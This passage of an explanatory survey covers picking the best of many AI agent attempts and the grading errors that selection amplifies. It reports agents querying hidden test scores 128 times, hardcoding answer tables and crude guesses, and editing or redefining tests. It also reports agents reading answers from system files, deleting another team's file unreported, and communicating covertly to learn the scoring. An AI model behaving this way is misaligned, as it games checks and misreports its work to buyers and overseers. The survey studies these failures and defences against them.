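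According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), Toledo and colleagues (2025) found that oracle selection would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that unreliable validation caused much of the problem. In earlier systems, agents often chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. An average model could then score very well because its validation set was easy or a bug inflated the result. Once such a model ranked first, the agent might build on it for the rest of the run.

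They designed a system, AIRA₂, that takes scoring out of the agents' hands. It divides the labelled data once, at random:

1. Agents use 80% to train their models.
2. A separate program scores each model on another 10% and shows the agents the score but not the answers.
3. The system uses the last 10% only to pick the final entry, and the agents never see scores from it.

The second part works like Kaggle's public leaderboard, and the third like its private one. Eight agents work at the same time, each on its own GPU. When an agent becomes free, the system gives it one or two earlier solutions to improve or combine, with better solutions more likely to be chosen.

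Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 contests, with three runs per contest. They also tested versions with one feature removed. The table shows the average percentile on the human leaderboard, where a higher number is better:

| Version | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
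| Eight agents that share no results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

When agents scored their own work, their results stopped improving after 24 hours, but with separate scoring they continued to improve. The difference was 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72. (The paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4, which don't match its table.) The full system's final entry was about 4 percentile points below the one that oracle selection would have chosen. This gap isn't directly comparable with Toledo and colleagues' figure, which counts medals.

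Hambardzumyan and colleagues then looked for adaptive overfitting, in which agents fit their models to the data behind the visible scores. This should have made those scores a worse guide to the final choice as the run continued. But choosing by the visible scores worked almost as well as choosing by scores the agents had never seen, and results kept improving with either method. They concluded that noisy and inconsistent evaluation had caused the earlier decline, but warned that overfitting could become a problem when agents have more computing power.

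This is good evidence that the visible scores still ranked the models well, but not that the scores were accurate, because the same model would have been chosen if all the leading models' scores were inflated by similar amounts. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't separate the benefit of a fixed validation set from the benefit of hiding its answers.

The version in which agents shared no results is a form of best-of-n selection. Independent attempts can't copy one another's mistakes or build on one another's discoveries. This version improved quickly at first, but after 72 hours it was only slightly ahead of a single agent that could build on its earlier work. Sharing results gave the full system a lead of almost 11 points.

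### Choosing among independent sessions

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared several ways to use 24 hours on one GPU. They ran the model GLM 5.2 on 29 past Kaggle contests. In best-of-n selection, the agent repeatedly started from scratch and worked for up to six hours per attempt. In the simplest alternative, it worked in one long session and could submit any number of models. Other methods gave each new session one of the earlier solutions to improve.

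In each case, they compared *self-selection*, which picks the submission with the best validation score reported by the agent, with oracle selection:

| Method | Percentile with self-selection | Percentile with oracle selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Independent sessions (best-of-n) | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Improve the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
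| Improve the solution with the best score | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balance good scores with less explored solutions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |

Best-of-n produced solutions about as good as those from the long session, but was worse at identifying them. With self-selection, the long session was ahead by 5.1 percentile points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.0). In the randomised test by Cole and colleagues, by contrast, two short runs usually lost to a long one even with oracle selection.

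A possible explanation is that each independent session designs its own validation set. A model that scores 0.92 on an easy set may be worse than one that scores 0.90 on a hard set. A long session can use the same set throughout, so its scores are easier to compare. The database firm would have the same problem if each agent timed its engine on different queries and the firm compared the reported times.

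Brilliantov and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and their tests of possible remedies give it mixed support. These tests used 12 hours per contest:

| Change to the independent sessions | Percentile with self-selection | Percentile with oracle selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Start all sessions from one simple solution | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| Give strict instructions for validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
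| Use one fixed validation set with hidden answers | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

Starting the sessions from a common solution reduced the difference most, and this was the only reduction clearly larger than chance would explain. But it also made the best solutions worse, so the final choice was no better. Using one fixed validation set should have made the scores directly comparable, yet it reduced the difference by less than a point. The common solution gave the sessions shared code as well as a shared way to validate their models, so the tests can't establish what caused the reduction.

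The advantage of a long session may also depend on the model. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, independent sessions averaged 4.0 percentile points better, though the long session won more medals.

### Tuning thresholds with 128 calls to the grader

In these Kaggle experiments, agents never saw their scores on the final test data. Some other benchmarks let agents request such scores while they work. *NatureBench* (2026), in which agents try to match published scientific results, provides a service that scores submissions without revealing the answers. Brilliantov and colleagues note that there is no limit on how often an agent can call it.

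*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what one agent did with a service of this kind. The agent, which used GLM-5.2, had to classify records in three data sets on network intrusions. It trained ordinary classifiers, which give each record a score, and then had to choose the score above which a record would count as an attack.

A careful researcher would choose the threshold on some of the training data. The agent instead wrote a script that did the following:

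1. Try a threshold and send the resulting predictions to the evaluation service.
2. Read the accuracy on the hidden test data.
3. Repeat with other thresholds.
4. Keep the threshold with the highest accuracy for each data set.

The log records 128 calls. The final thresholds were 0.99992, 0.9955 and 0.9138. Fei and colleagues argue that the search produced much of the agent's reported lead over the best published result. An AI judge had nevertheless marked the run as valid.

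This is adaptive overfitting within a single run. A Kaggle team limited to five submissions a day would need almost four weeks to make 128, and the final ranking would use different data. Here the same hidden data guided the search and produced the final score.

The size of the error depends partly on the amount of test data. If the agent had fixed 128 thresholds in advance and tested them on 10,000 records, there would be at least a 95% chance that every score was within about 2.1 percentage points of the true accuracy. But the search could also adapt the thresholds to a real difference between the training and test data, such as a different proportion of attacks. That would help the buyer only if future data had the same proportion.

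Most agents with this kind of access seem to use it sparingly. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had a tool that scored their work against the test answers. The researchers flagged a run if the agent used the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeated calls followed file edits with no code run in between. This pattern suggests the agent was adjusting its answers to raise the score.

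Of the 4,800 runs, 210 (4.4%) were flagged. Most were on a task that involved estimating galaxy redshifts, where one run called the tool 111 times. Removing the flagged runs barely changed the overall results, lowering one model's score from 0.923 to 0.922 and another's from 0.889 to 0.878.

Such runs could matter more in best-of-n selection, because a buyer keeps the highest score instead of the average. On the redshift task, the researchers flagged 10 to 15% of runs. At those rates, eight independent runs would include at least one flagged run 57 to 73% of the time. If the buyer used the same test data to pick the winner, a flagged run would have an advantage.

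## Entries that exploit the grader

If the buyer adds more test cases of the same kind, an overfit entry loses most of its advantage, but an exploit keeps its advantage because it depends on a flaw in the grading rule, not on the particular test cases.

Suppose one team adjusts its engine's memory settings until 100 sample queries run 3% faster. If the database firm tests the engine on 10,000 queries, any part of the gain that came from quirks of the original 100 will shrink, because a few settings can't suit the quirks of all 10,000. Another team's engine sorts all the data before the clock starts. It will look just as fast on 10,000 queries as on 100, and the firm will discover the problem only if it starts the clock earlier.

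### Stored answers and lucky guesses

Some entries are harder to classify. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, including a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up each test program in the table and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

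This looks like extreme overfitting, because the program fits the visible cases and nothing else. But a thousand more visible cases wouldn't reduce its score, since the agent could simply make the table longer. If the buyer grades on visible cases, the table is an exploit, and the flaw in the rule is that entrants can see the cases that count. If the buyer grades on hidden cases, the table just fails. The test for an exploit therefore has to specify whether the extra cases are visible:

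| Entry | With many more visible cases | With hidden cases of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Engine with settings tuned to the sample queries | Loses most of its false advantage | Loses its false advantage |
| Table of stored answers | Keeps its score | Fails |
| Program that guesses the usual answer | Keeps its score if the guess is usually right | Keeps its score if the guess is usually right |
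| Engine that works before the clock starts | Keeps its score | Keeps its score |

The third row describes a common kind of shortcut. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents difficult programming problems and withheld up to ten test cases for each. One program by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, calculated the answer properly for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones, because 0 was probably right for most of them. *EvilGenie* calls this a heuristic solution and counts it separately from stored answers. On 145 clearly stated problems, 20.7% of Claude Code's solutions were heuristic, and 2.1% used stored answers.

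Three of the heuristic solutions passed the hidden tests too, because the test cases were poorly distributed. But four honest solutions by the three agents in the study passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, for example because they were too slow for the largest case. Hidden test results therefore don't prove whether a solution is honest or an exploit.

A flaw in the rule can mislead a buyer even when nobody exploits it. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. It passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, but only 83.3% of *SpecBench*'s hidden tests. In almost all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program. Every program in the standard suite was valid, so adding more valid programs would never have revealed the problem.

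### How selection multiplies rare exploits

Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of finding an exploit that outscores all honest work. The winner is honest only if none of the *n* attempts finds it, so the chance that the winner is an exploit is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 7.7% | 39.5% |
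| 5% | 5% | 33.7% | 92.3% |

For rare exploits, eight attempts make an exploit almost eight times as likely to be the result the buyer uses.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that *p* is the same for every task, and that every exploit beats every honest attempt. If exploits scored no better than other attempts, the winner would be an exploit 1% of the time for any *n*.

The last assumption is often false. In the *EvilGenie* experiment, Codex hardcoded answers for 0.7% of the clearly stated problems, but for four of nine problems with faulty tests. One of these asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but the test accepted only one of the many valid pairs. An agent could hardly pass without hardcoding that pair, and it would have the same incentive to do so on every new attempt.

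The next table shows three ways an average rate of 1% could arise. Attempts at the same task are independent once that task's rate is fixed.

| How exploits are spread over tasks | Winner is an exploit, *n* = 8 | Winner is an exploit, *n* = 50 | All eight attempts are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of attempts on every task | 7.7% | 39.5% | Almost never |
| 10% of attempts on a tenth of tasks | 5.7% | 9.9% | Almost never |
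| Every attempt on 1% of tasks | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average rate of exploits, the winner is less likely to be an exploit if exploits cluster on certain tasks. But on those tasks, the buyer may have no honest attempt to fall back on, as almost happened with Gemini 4 Argon on the MicroPython task.

Attempts can also influence one another. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated and tried to learn how the scoring worked. If eight agents each had a 1% chance of finding an exploit and shared whatever they found, the chance of an exploit winning would still be 7.7%, but all eight entries might contain it.

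A search that builds on earlier versions can go wrong in the same way as a buyer who picks the top scorer. Codex produced its table of stored answers while working under AIDE, a program that repeatedly has an agent extend or repair promising versions of its code. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the table over the compiler because the table passed 97% of the visible tests.

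### Competition and mechanical work

Selection picks out exploits even if the entrants don't care about winning. If they do care, a prize may also lead them to work more on things that raise the score but have little value for the buyer. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models this with two kinds of effort. Creative effort, such as inventing a new method, is more productive for more able people. Mechanical effort, such as trying hundreds of settings, is equally productive for everyone, and AI tools make it more productive. The buyer wants creative work but sees only the overall performance.

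An entrant of ability *θ* who puts in creative effort *a* and mechanical effort *b* has an average performance of

*ν*(*a*, *θ*) + *ξ*(*b*)

Both functions have diminishing returns, and the cost depends on the total *a* + *b*. Entrants gain from prizes and from performance itself, for example through reputation. Qiu and colleagues compare what people do in a contest with what they would do without prizes. They say an entrant manipulates performance if the contest increases the entrant's mechanical effort but not their creative effort.

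A simple example shows how this works. Let performance be *θ* × ln(1 + *a*) + 2 × ln(1 + *b*), and let effort cost (*a* + *b*)²/2. Without a contest, a unit of performance is worth 1 to the entrant. Suppose the prospect of a prize raises this to 3. (In the full model, the increase depends on the rivals and on the entrant's own ability.)

| Ability | Creative effort alone | Mechanical effort alone | Creative effort in a contest | Mechanical effort in a contest |
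|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The least able entrant does only mechanical work in both cases, and does twice as much of it in the contest. The most able entrant starts to do some mechanical work in the contest, but also does much more creative work. In this model, competition adds effort without reducing anyone's creative effort, but for the least able entrants all the extra effort is mechanical.

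Qiu and colleagues conclude that larger gaps between the prizes reduce the number of people who manipulate. This conclusion depends partly on how they define manipulation. If the prize raised the value of performance to 10 in the example, the least able entrant would put in 0.2 units of creative effort and 3.9 of mechanical effort. That entrant would no longer count as manipulating, although almost all the extra effort would still be mechanical. The model also predicts that if AI tools make mechanical work productive enough, even the most able entrants will do only mechanical work, and scores will no longer reflect ability.

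Qiu and colleagues tested the model against code that entrants had shared from 28 Kaggle contests held between 2010 and 2021. A language model labelled each technique in the code as creative or mechanical. The average entrant used about 0.9 creative techniques, and those whom Kaggle ranked as expert coders used about 0.4 more than other entrants in the same contest. Experts and other entrants used similar numbers of mechanical techniques.

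This supports the idea that more able people do more creative work. But the data include no comparison with people working outside a contest, so they can't show that competition caused any manipulation. The labels were also uncertain, since a stronger language model gave the same label to only 63% of the techniques first labelled creative.

The contest model's predictions depend on entrants who want to win, prefer less effort to more and differ in ability. Eight runs of one fixed AI model have no stake in the ranking and the same underlying ability, so they don't fit this description. Firms that enter agents in a contest fit it much better. A firm with a weak model might spend its budget on tuning against the visible tests, while a firm with a strong one might also pay for longer and more original work. Training on best-of-*k* rewards could also favour exploits if they produce the highest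 scores, but this effect would not depend on differences in ability between rivals.

Mechanical work may not be equally productive for everyone, even among firms. Finding a flaw in a grader can take considerable skill, so a stronger model may be better at both honest work and exploits.

### How often agents exploit graders

Researchers often call exploits *reward hacking*, but they define the term in different ways, so their rates are hard to compare.

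Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests. The visible tests check a program's features one at a time, and the hidden tests check them in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test might do both in the same query. The written specification requires these combinations to work, and a reference program passes all the tests.

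Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests under each of three search methods. Gaps tended to be larger for weaker models and could also be larger on bigger projects. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the reference program's length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

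Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare, so the gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't measure how often agents exploit the grader. One typical database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it joined and grouped data in separate pieces of code that couldn't share information. Giving agents visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

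In an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), the same four researchers had agents improve code over 100 steps. On 43 tasks, agents could time a small graphics-processor program on its own, while the hidden test measured how fast a whole AI model trained using that program. On another ten tasks, from the ALE-Bench benchmark, agents saw their scores on some of the test cases, and the hidden test used all of them.

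The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the hidden one didn't. By this definition, the rate was 73.8% on the graphics tasks and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. The gap between visible and hidden success rates widened from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

These figures include a lot of honest work. If a program takes up 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1% overall, which could easily disappear in the noise. On ALE-Bench, the researchers describe the problem as overfitting to the visible cases. Still, the study shows that many visible improvements were worth nothing to the buyer. Asking agents to review each apparent improvement for signs of reward hacking reduced the rate on the graphics tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%.

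Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, measures behaviour more directly. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The last column shows what the magnification formula would give for eight attempts:

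| Model | Share of runs with cheating | At least one in eight runs, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Nearly 100% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high as averages over the scenarios, because some scenarios are likely to tempt agents more than others. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than exploits of a grader. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams, and deleted a large file that another team was still using without reporting it. A buyer would want to know about this behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily produce a higher score.

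The rates aren't estimates for ordinary engineering work either. In the 26 tasks Cole and colleagues studied, agents attempted exploits in only 1.3% of runs. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor for cheating may have missed some cases.

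### Impossible tasks and stricter prompts

*ImpossibleBench* uses tests that contradict the written instructions, so no program that follows the instructions can pass. For example, the instructions may ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. An agent should follow the instructions and fail the test. Passing therefore counts as cheating, which avoids the problem of deciding which high scores were earned honestly.

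Agents could see and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Some changed the tests or wrote special code for the tested inputs. Others redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated. On one set of short programming tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest prompt. The loosest prompt told models both to follow the instructions and to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating may have been an attempt to obey a contradictory request.

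Stricter wording helped much less on tasks that involved repairing large software projects, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time with a strict prompt and 66% with a looser one. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance, although they could still write special code for the tested inputs.

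These rates come from situations where an agent must either cheat or fail, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat when they could succeed honestly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, later tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges that agents could solve, each with a hidden piece of text to find. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test system's files.

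When the prompt gave no instruction about cheating, 37.1% of the passing runs involved it, so a buyer who accepted any pass would often have received a result that the agent hadn't earned. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often when told not to. Even at 8.5%, eight independent runs would include at least one with cheating about half the time.

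## Rules for choosing and accepting a winner

A buyer with eight finished attempts has to decide which one is best and whether it is good enough to use. Buyers often rely on the top score for both decisions, but a scoring error can affect one decision without affecting the other. For example, if the attempts are database engines and the test queries inflate every score by 15 points, the buyer will still choose the same engine, but may install it even though it is worse than the current one.

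A contest sponsor usually has to award the prize, so it only chooses the winner, while a firm that runs an agent can choose the best attempt and then decide whether to accept it.

Software repair shows why the second decision, whether to accept the winner, matters. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bugs from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one by writing a patch (a change to the code) that passes hidden tests. METR (2026) found that the projects' maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human programmer would. The same is true when a buyer installs the winning attempt unchanged.

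### What each rule corrects

| Rule | Error it reduces | Error it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide the winner on a private score | Adaptive overfitting to the visible scores | Winner's curse on the private score; exploits | Uses data that could have helped the entrants |
| Give fewer or coarser scores during the work | Adaptive overfitting | Winner's curse; exploits | Honest entrants learn less |
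| Score the finalists on fresh cases | Lucky scores on the original cases | Flaws in the grading rule | More cases and more grading |
| Add cases of a different kind | Entries that work only on familiar cases | Failures that no case covers | Someone must design the cases, and they may be unfair |
| Inspect the winner | Exploits | Exploits the inspector misses | Time, and false alarms |
| Set a minimum standard | Accepting the best of a bad group | Choosing the wrong one of several good entries | Some good entries fail |
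| Limit *n* | Exploits and large errors that become more likely with more attempts | Errors present in every attempt | Fewer chances of an excellent result |

### Scoring the attempts again

Suppose again that the true values and grading errors of the eight engines both have a standard deviation of 10. Picking the top scorer gains 10.1 points of true value on average. If the firm scores every engine a second time with independent errors and picks the highest average, the variance of the error falls from 100 to 50, and the gain becomes

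1.42 × 100/√(100 + 50) = 11.6

The firm can get most of this improvement by scoring only the top two again and choosing the one with the higher average:

| Engines scored again | Extra scores | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.1 |
| The winner | 1 | 10.1 |
| The top two | 2 | 11.2 |
| All eight | 8 | 11.6 |

Scoring only the winner again can't change which engine wins, but it gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's value. If the average engine is worth 70, the winner's original score will be about 90 on average and its fresh score about 80, which matches its expected true value. The firm should not report the average of the two scores, about 85, because it is still about 5 points too high, half the original score's bias from the winner's curse. A single fresh score is imprecise, since its error has a standard deviation of 10.

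If the firm uses the second scores to choose between finalists, the winner's second score will again tend to be too high. The firm then needs a third set of cases to get an unbiased estimate. The errors in the second scores must also be independent of those in the first, so the second scores should come from different queries.

### Testing the winner against a minimum standard

Suppose the firm will replace its old engine only if the new one is faster on at least 80% of customers' queries. It tests the winner on 100 fresh queries, chosen at random from those that customers send, and the new engine is faster on 85. This could easily happen by luck if the true share were slightly below 80%, so the firm calculates a lower bound. If the engine is faster on a share *p* of *n* queries, an approximate one-sided 95% lower bound is

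*p* − 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 85 out of 100, the bound is about 79%, so the engine fails. For 340 out of 400, which is also 85%, the bound is about 82%, so it passes. (An exact calculation gives 78% and 82%, which lead to the same decisions.)

A strict standard based on few cases rejects many good engines. Under the exact calculation, an engine must be faster on at least 87 of 100 queries, or 334 of 400, to pass. An engine that is truly faster on 85% of queries would pass the smaller test 35% of the time and the larger one 82% of the time.

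Rare disasters need a separate standard, because an engine that is fast on most queries can still occasionally return a wrong answer. If it answers 300 random queries without a mistake, the firm can be 95% confident that the engine's error rate is below 1%. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 queries without a mistake.

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano et al., 2025) tests acceptance rules for an agent that repairs bugs in Google's code. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and estimates the agent's chance of success. If the estimate is below 50%, the system skips the bug. After the agent finishes, the system discards patches that fail to build or break existing tests. A model then describes what a correct fix should do and, in a second call, judges the patch against that description and gives a confidence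 score.

They ran the agent 20 times on each of 174 bugs reported by people. A patch succeeded if it passed a hidden test that reproduced the bug:

| Rule | Bugs with a patch to show | Chance that one patch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Show every patch | 174 | 11% |
| Skip bugs that look too hard | 39 | 21% |
| Also reject patches that the judge considers wrong | 33 | 29% |
| Keep only the top quarter of patches by confidence | 25 | 35% |
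| Keep only the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

Patches that passed the strictest rule were almost five times as likely to succeed, but nearly half of them still failed. The rules also lost many good fixes. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in its 20 attempts, but the prediction step alone skipped about 30 of those.

A buyer who can examine several attempts may not need such a strict filter. For 50 bugs found by automated checkers, Cambronero and colleagues first removed patches that failed a known test for the bug. A single remaining patch was correct about 50% of the time, and at least one of four was correct 74% of the time. When they also applied the AI judge's filter, the success rate with up to four patches was lower than 74%.

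An automatic system must also be able to reject every attempt. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes a patch selector used in production that looks first for a valid fix with a valid test, then for a valid fix alone, and selects no patch if it finds neither.

### Keeping hidden cases useful

A private final score is most reliable if the buyer uses it once. In *FML-bench* (2026), a set of 18 machine learning research tasks, for example, agents see only validation scores while they work. When their budget runs out, the system picks the version with the best validation score and runs it once on test data the agents never saw.

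Hidden data become less useful if the firm keeps reusing them. Suppose it rejects an engine, changes the agent's instructions, and tests the next engine on the same 400 queries. If every engine is truly faster on exactly 80% of queries and the errors are independent, the best result after 20 such rounds will average about 83.7%, just above the 83.5% needed to pass. Repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely even if the agent never sees a score. To guard against this, the firm can use new queries each time or require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

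Holding back data for scoring also leaves agents less to work with. In the system that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built, the agents could not train on the 20% of labelled data held back, and the system submitted its final model without retraining it on the full data. The benefit of outside scoring still clearly outweighed the loss of training data.

Showing entrants fewer or coarser scores during the work keeps the hidden cases useful for longer. The Ladder, for example, shows a new score only after a clear improvement. But this also gives honest entrants less information about which changes helped, and in the Kaggle contests and student experiments described earlier, live leaderboards usually kept people working longer. An agent needs feedback to find mistakes but doesn't need a leaderboard for motivation, so a buyer can give it plenty of practice cases with detailed results and keep the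 final cases separate.

Coarse scores are useful for limiting feedback but unsuitable for choosing the winner. Cole and colleagues cut off their scaled scores at 0 and 1, which meant that attempts with different raw results could get the same scaled score, so they selected attempts by their raw development results.

More hidden cases of the same kind can't expose a weakness that none of them tests. The database firm might therefore add cases with larger tables, new combinations of operations and different servers. These cases should still match the firm's needs and the instructions it gave. For example, if a query doesn't specify the order of its results, a test that requires one order will reject correct engines.

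OpenAI found that coding benchmarks that reuse tests from real software projects can reject valid solutions, because programmers wrote those tests to check one specific change. Before using a new test to reject an agent's work, a buyer can check that several different correct solutions pass it.

### Inspecting the winner and limiting attempts

Inspection can catch exploits that more test cases would miss. In the earlier example where each of eight attempts has a 5% chance of containing a winning exploit, the winner is an exploit 34% of the time. If an inspector catches 90% of exploits, never rejects honest work, and moves to the next highest scorer after each rejection, the firm accepts an exploit 3.9% of the time.

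This calculation assumes that the inspector's mistakes are independent. If all the exploits use the same trick and the inspector doesn't recognise it, checking the runner-up won't help.

Using several AI judges adds limited protection because they often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies as judges. Each was 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. Combining leading models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information among the groups tested.

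Cutting the number of attempts from eight to four also lowers the chance that the winner is an exploit, from 34% to 19% before inspection. But in the example without exploits, it would reduce the gain in true value from 10.1 points to 7.3. Limiting attempts is most useful when the buyer can't improve the grader and has evidence that *n* is near the hacking threshold, beyond which more selection reduces true value. The money saved could pay for a longer run, which usually did better than two short ones in the randomised test described earlier.

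### Penalising unfamiliar attempts

A grader trained on ordinary answers may give unreliable scores to unusual ones, and the best of many attempts is more likely to be unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the grader. Their grader is a reward model, and the method works as follows:

1. Use the language model to write ordinary answers to a set of training questions.
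2. Pass the answers through the first layers of the reward model and record its internal features, the numbers with which it represents each answer.
3. Train a second network to predict those features.
4. For each new answer, measure how far the prediction is from the actual features.
5. Subtract a multiple of this prediction error from the reward model's score, and pick the answer with the highest result.

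The adjusted score is therefore

reward model's score − *λ* × prediction error

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The second network should predict familiar answers well and unfamiliar ones badly. It doesn't need to know which answers are correct.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, choosing from up to 512 answers per question. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The other two tests used harder mathematics problems and a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks:

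| Accuracy with 512 answers | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline caused by selecting among too many attempts. Accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%, while accuracy with the combined score peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Picking the most familiar answer without the reward model worked better on both of the harder sets, so using the reward model lowered accuracy there.

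The choice of features mattered. When Yu and colleagues trained the second network to predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers never exceeded 75%. Larger versions of the second network had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones but gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because they could also predict the features of unusual answers.

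The penalty measures familiarity rather than correctness. In one example, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format fell from first out of 1,000 under the reward model to 996th with the penalty. On another question, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore have come from removing badly formatted answers, which a simple check could also do.

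Good original work can also look unfamiliar, so a database engine with a new design might deserve its high score but lose to an ordinary engine after the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that their method improves on best-of-n selection in a simplified model, but they assume that the unfamiliar features of an answer contribute nothing to its true value. That assumption is reasonable for a school mathematics problem with one correct answer, but poor for a buyer who wants an original design. Such a buyer could use a high prediction error as a reason to test an attempt more thoroughly instead of lowering its score.

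### Choosing patches by agreement

A buyer can also compare the attempts with one another. If correct solutions tend to be alike and mistakes tend to differ, the attempt that most resembles the others is more likely to be correct. This method needs no hidden tests, so agents have no test flaws to exploit.

Agreement can mean similar behaviour or similar code. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) runs all the candidate programs on the same inputs and picks the one whose outputs match the others' most often. It counts partial matches because two good programs may differ on an unusual case. The database firm could use this method to check the engines' answers, but it would still have to time the engines, because those that return the same answers can run at very different speeds.

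Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, compare the code itself. Their method, PatchFusion, chooses a patch for a bug without running any tests:

1. Combine identical patches and count how often each one occurs.
2. Group patches that edit the same files and use similar names.
3. Pick a representative patch from the group with the strongest support.
4. Where possible, rebuild that patch from edits that appear in more than one attempt, leaving out the others.

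The last step, combining patches, can produce a correct patch even when every attempt is wrong. In one case, all six patches for a bug in Django, a web framework, failed. The fix required two changes, and each appeared in three patches, but no patch had a working version of both. PatchFusion combined the two changes into a patch that passed.

The main tests used patches from six systems for SWE-bench Verified and seven models for a version with several programming languages:

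| Method | Verified (500 bugs) | Multilingual (300 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
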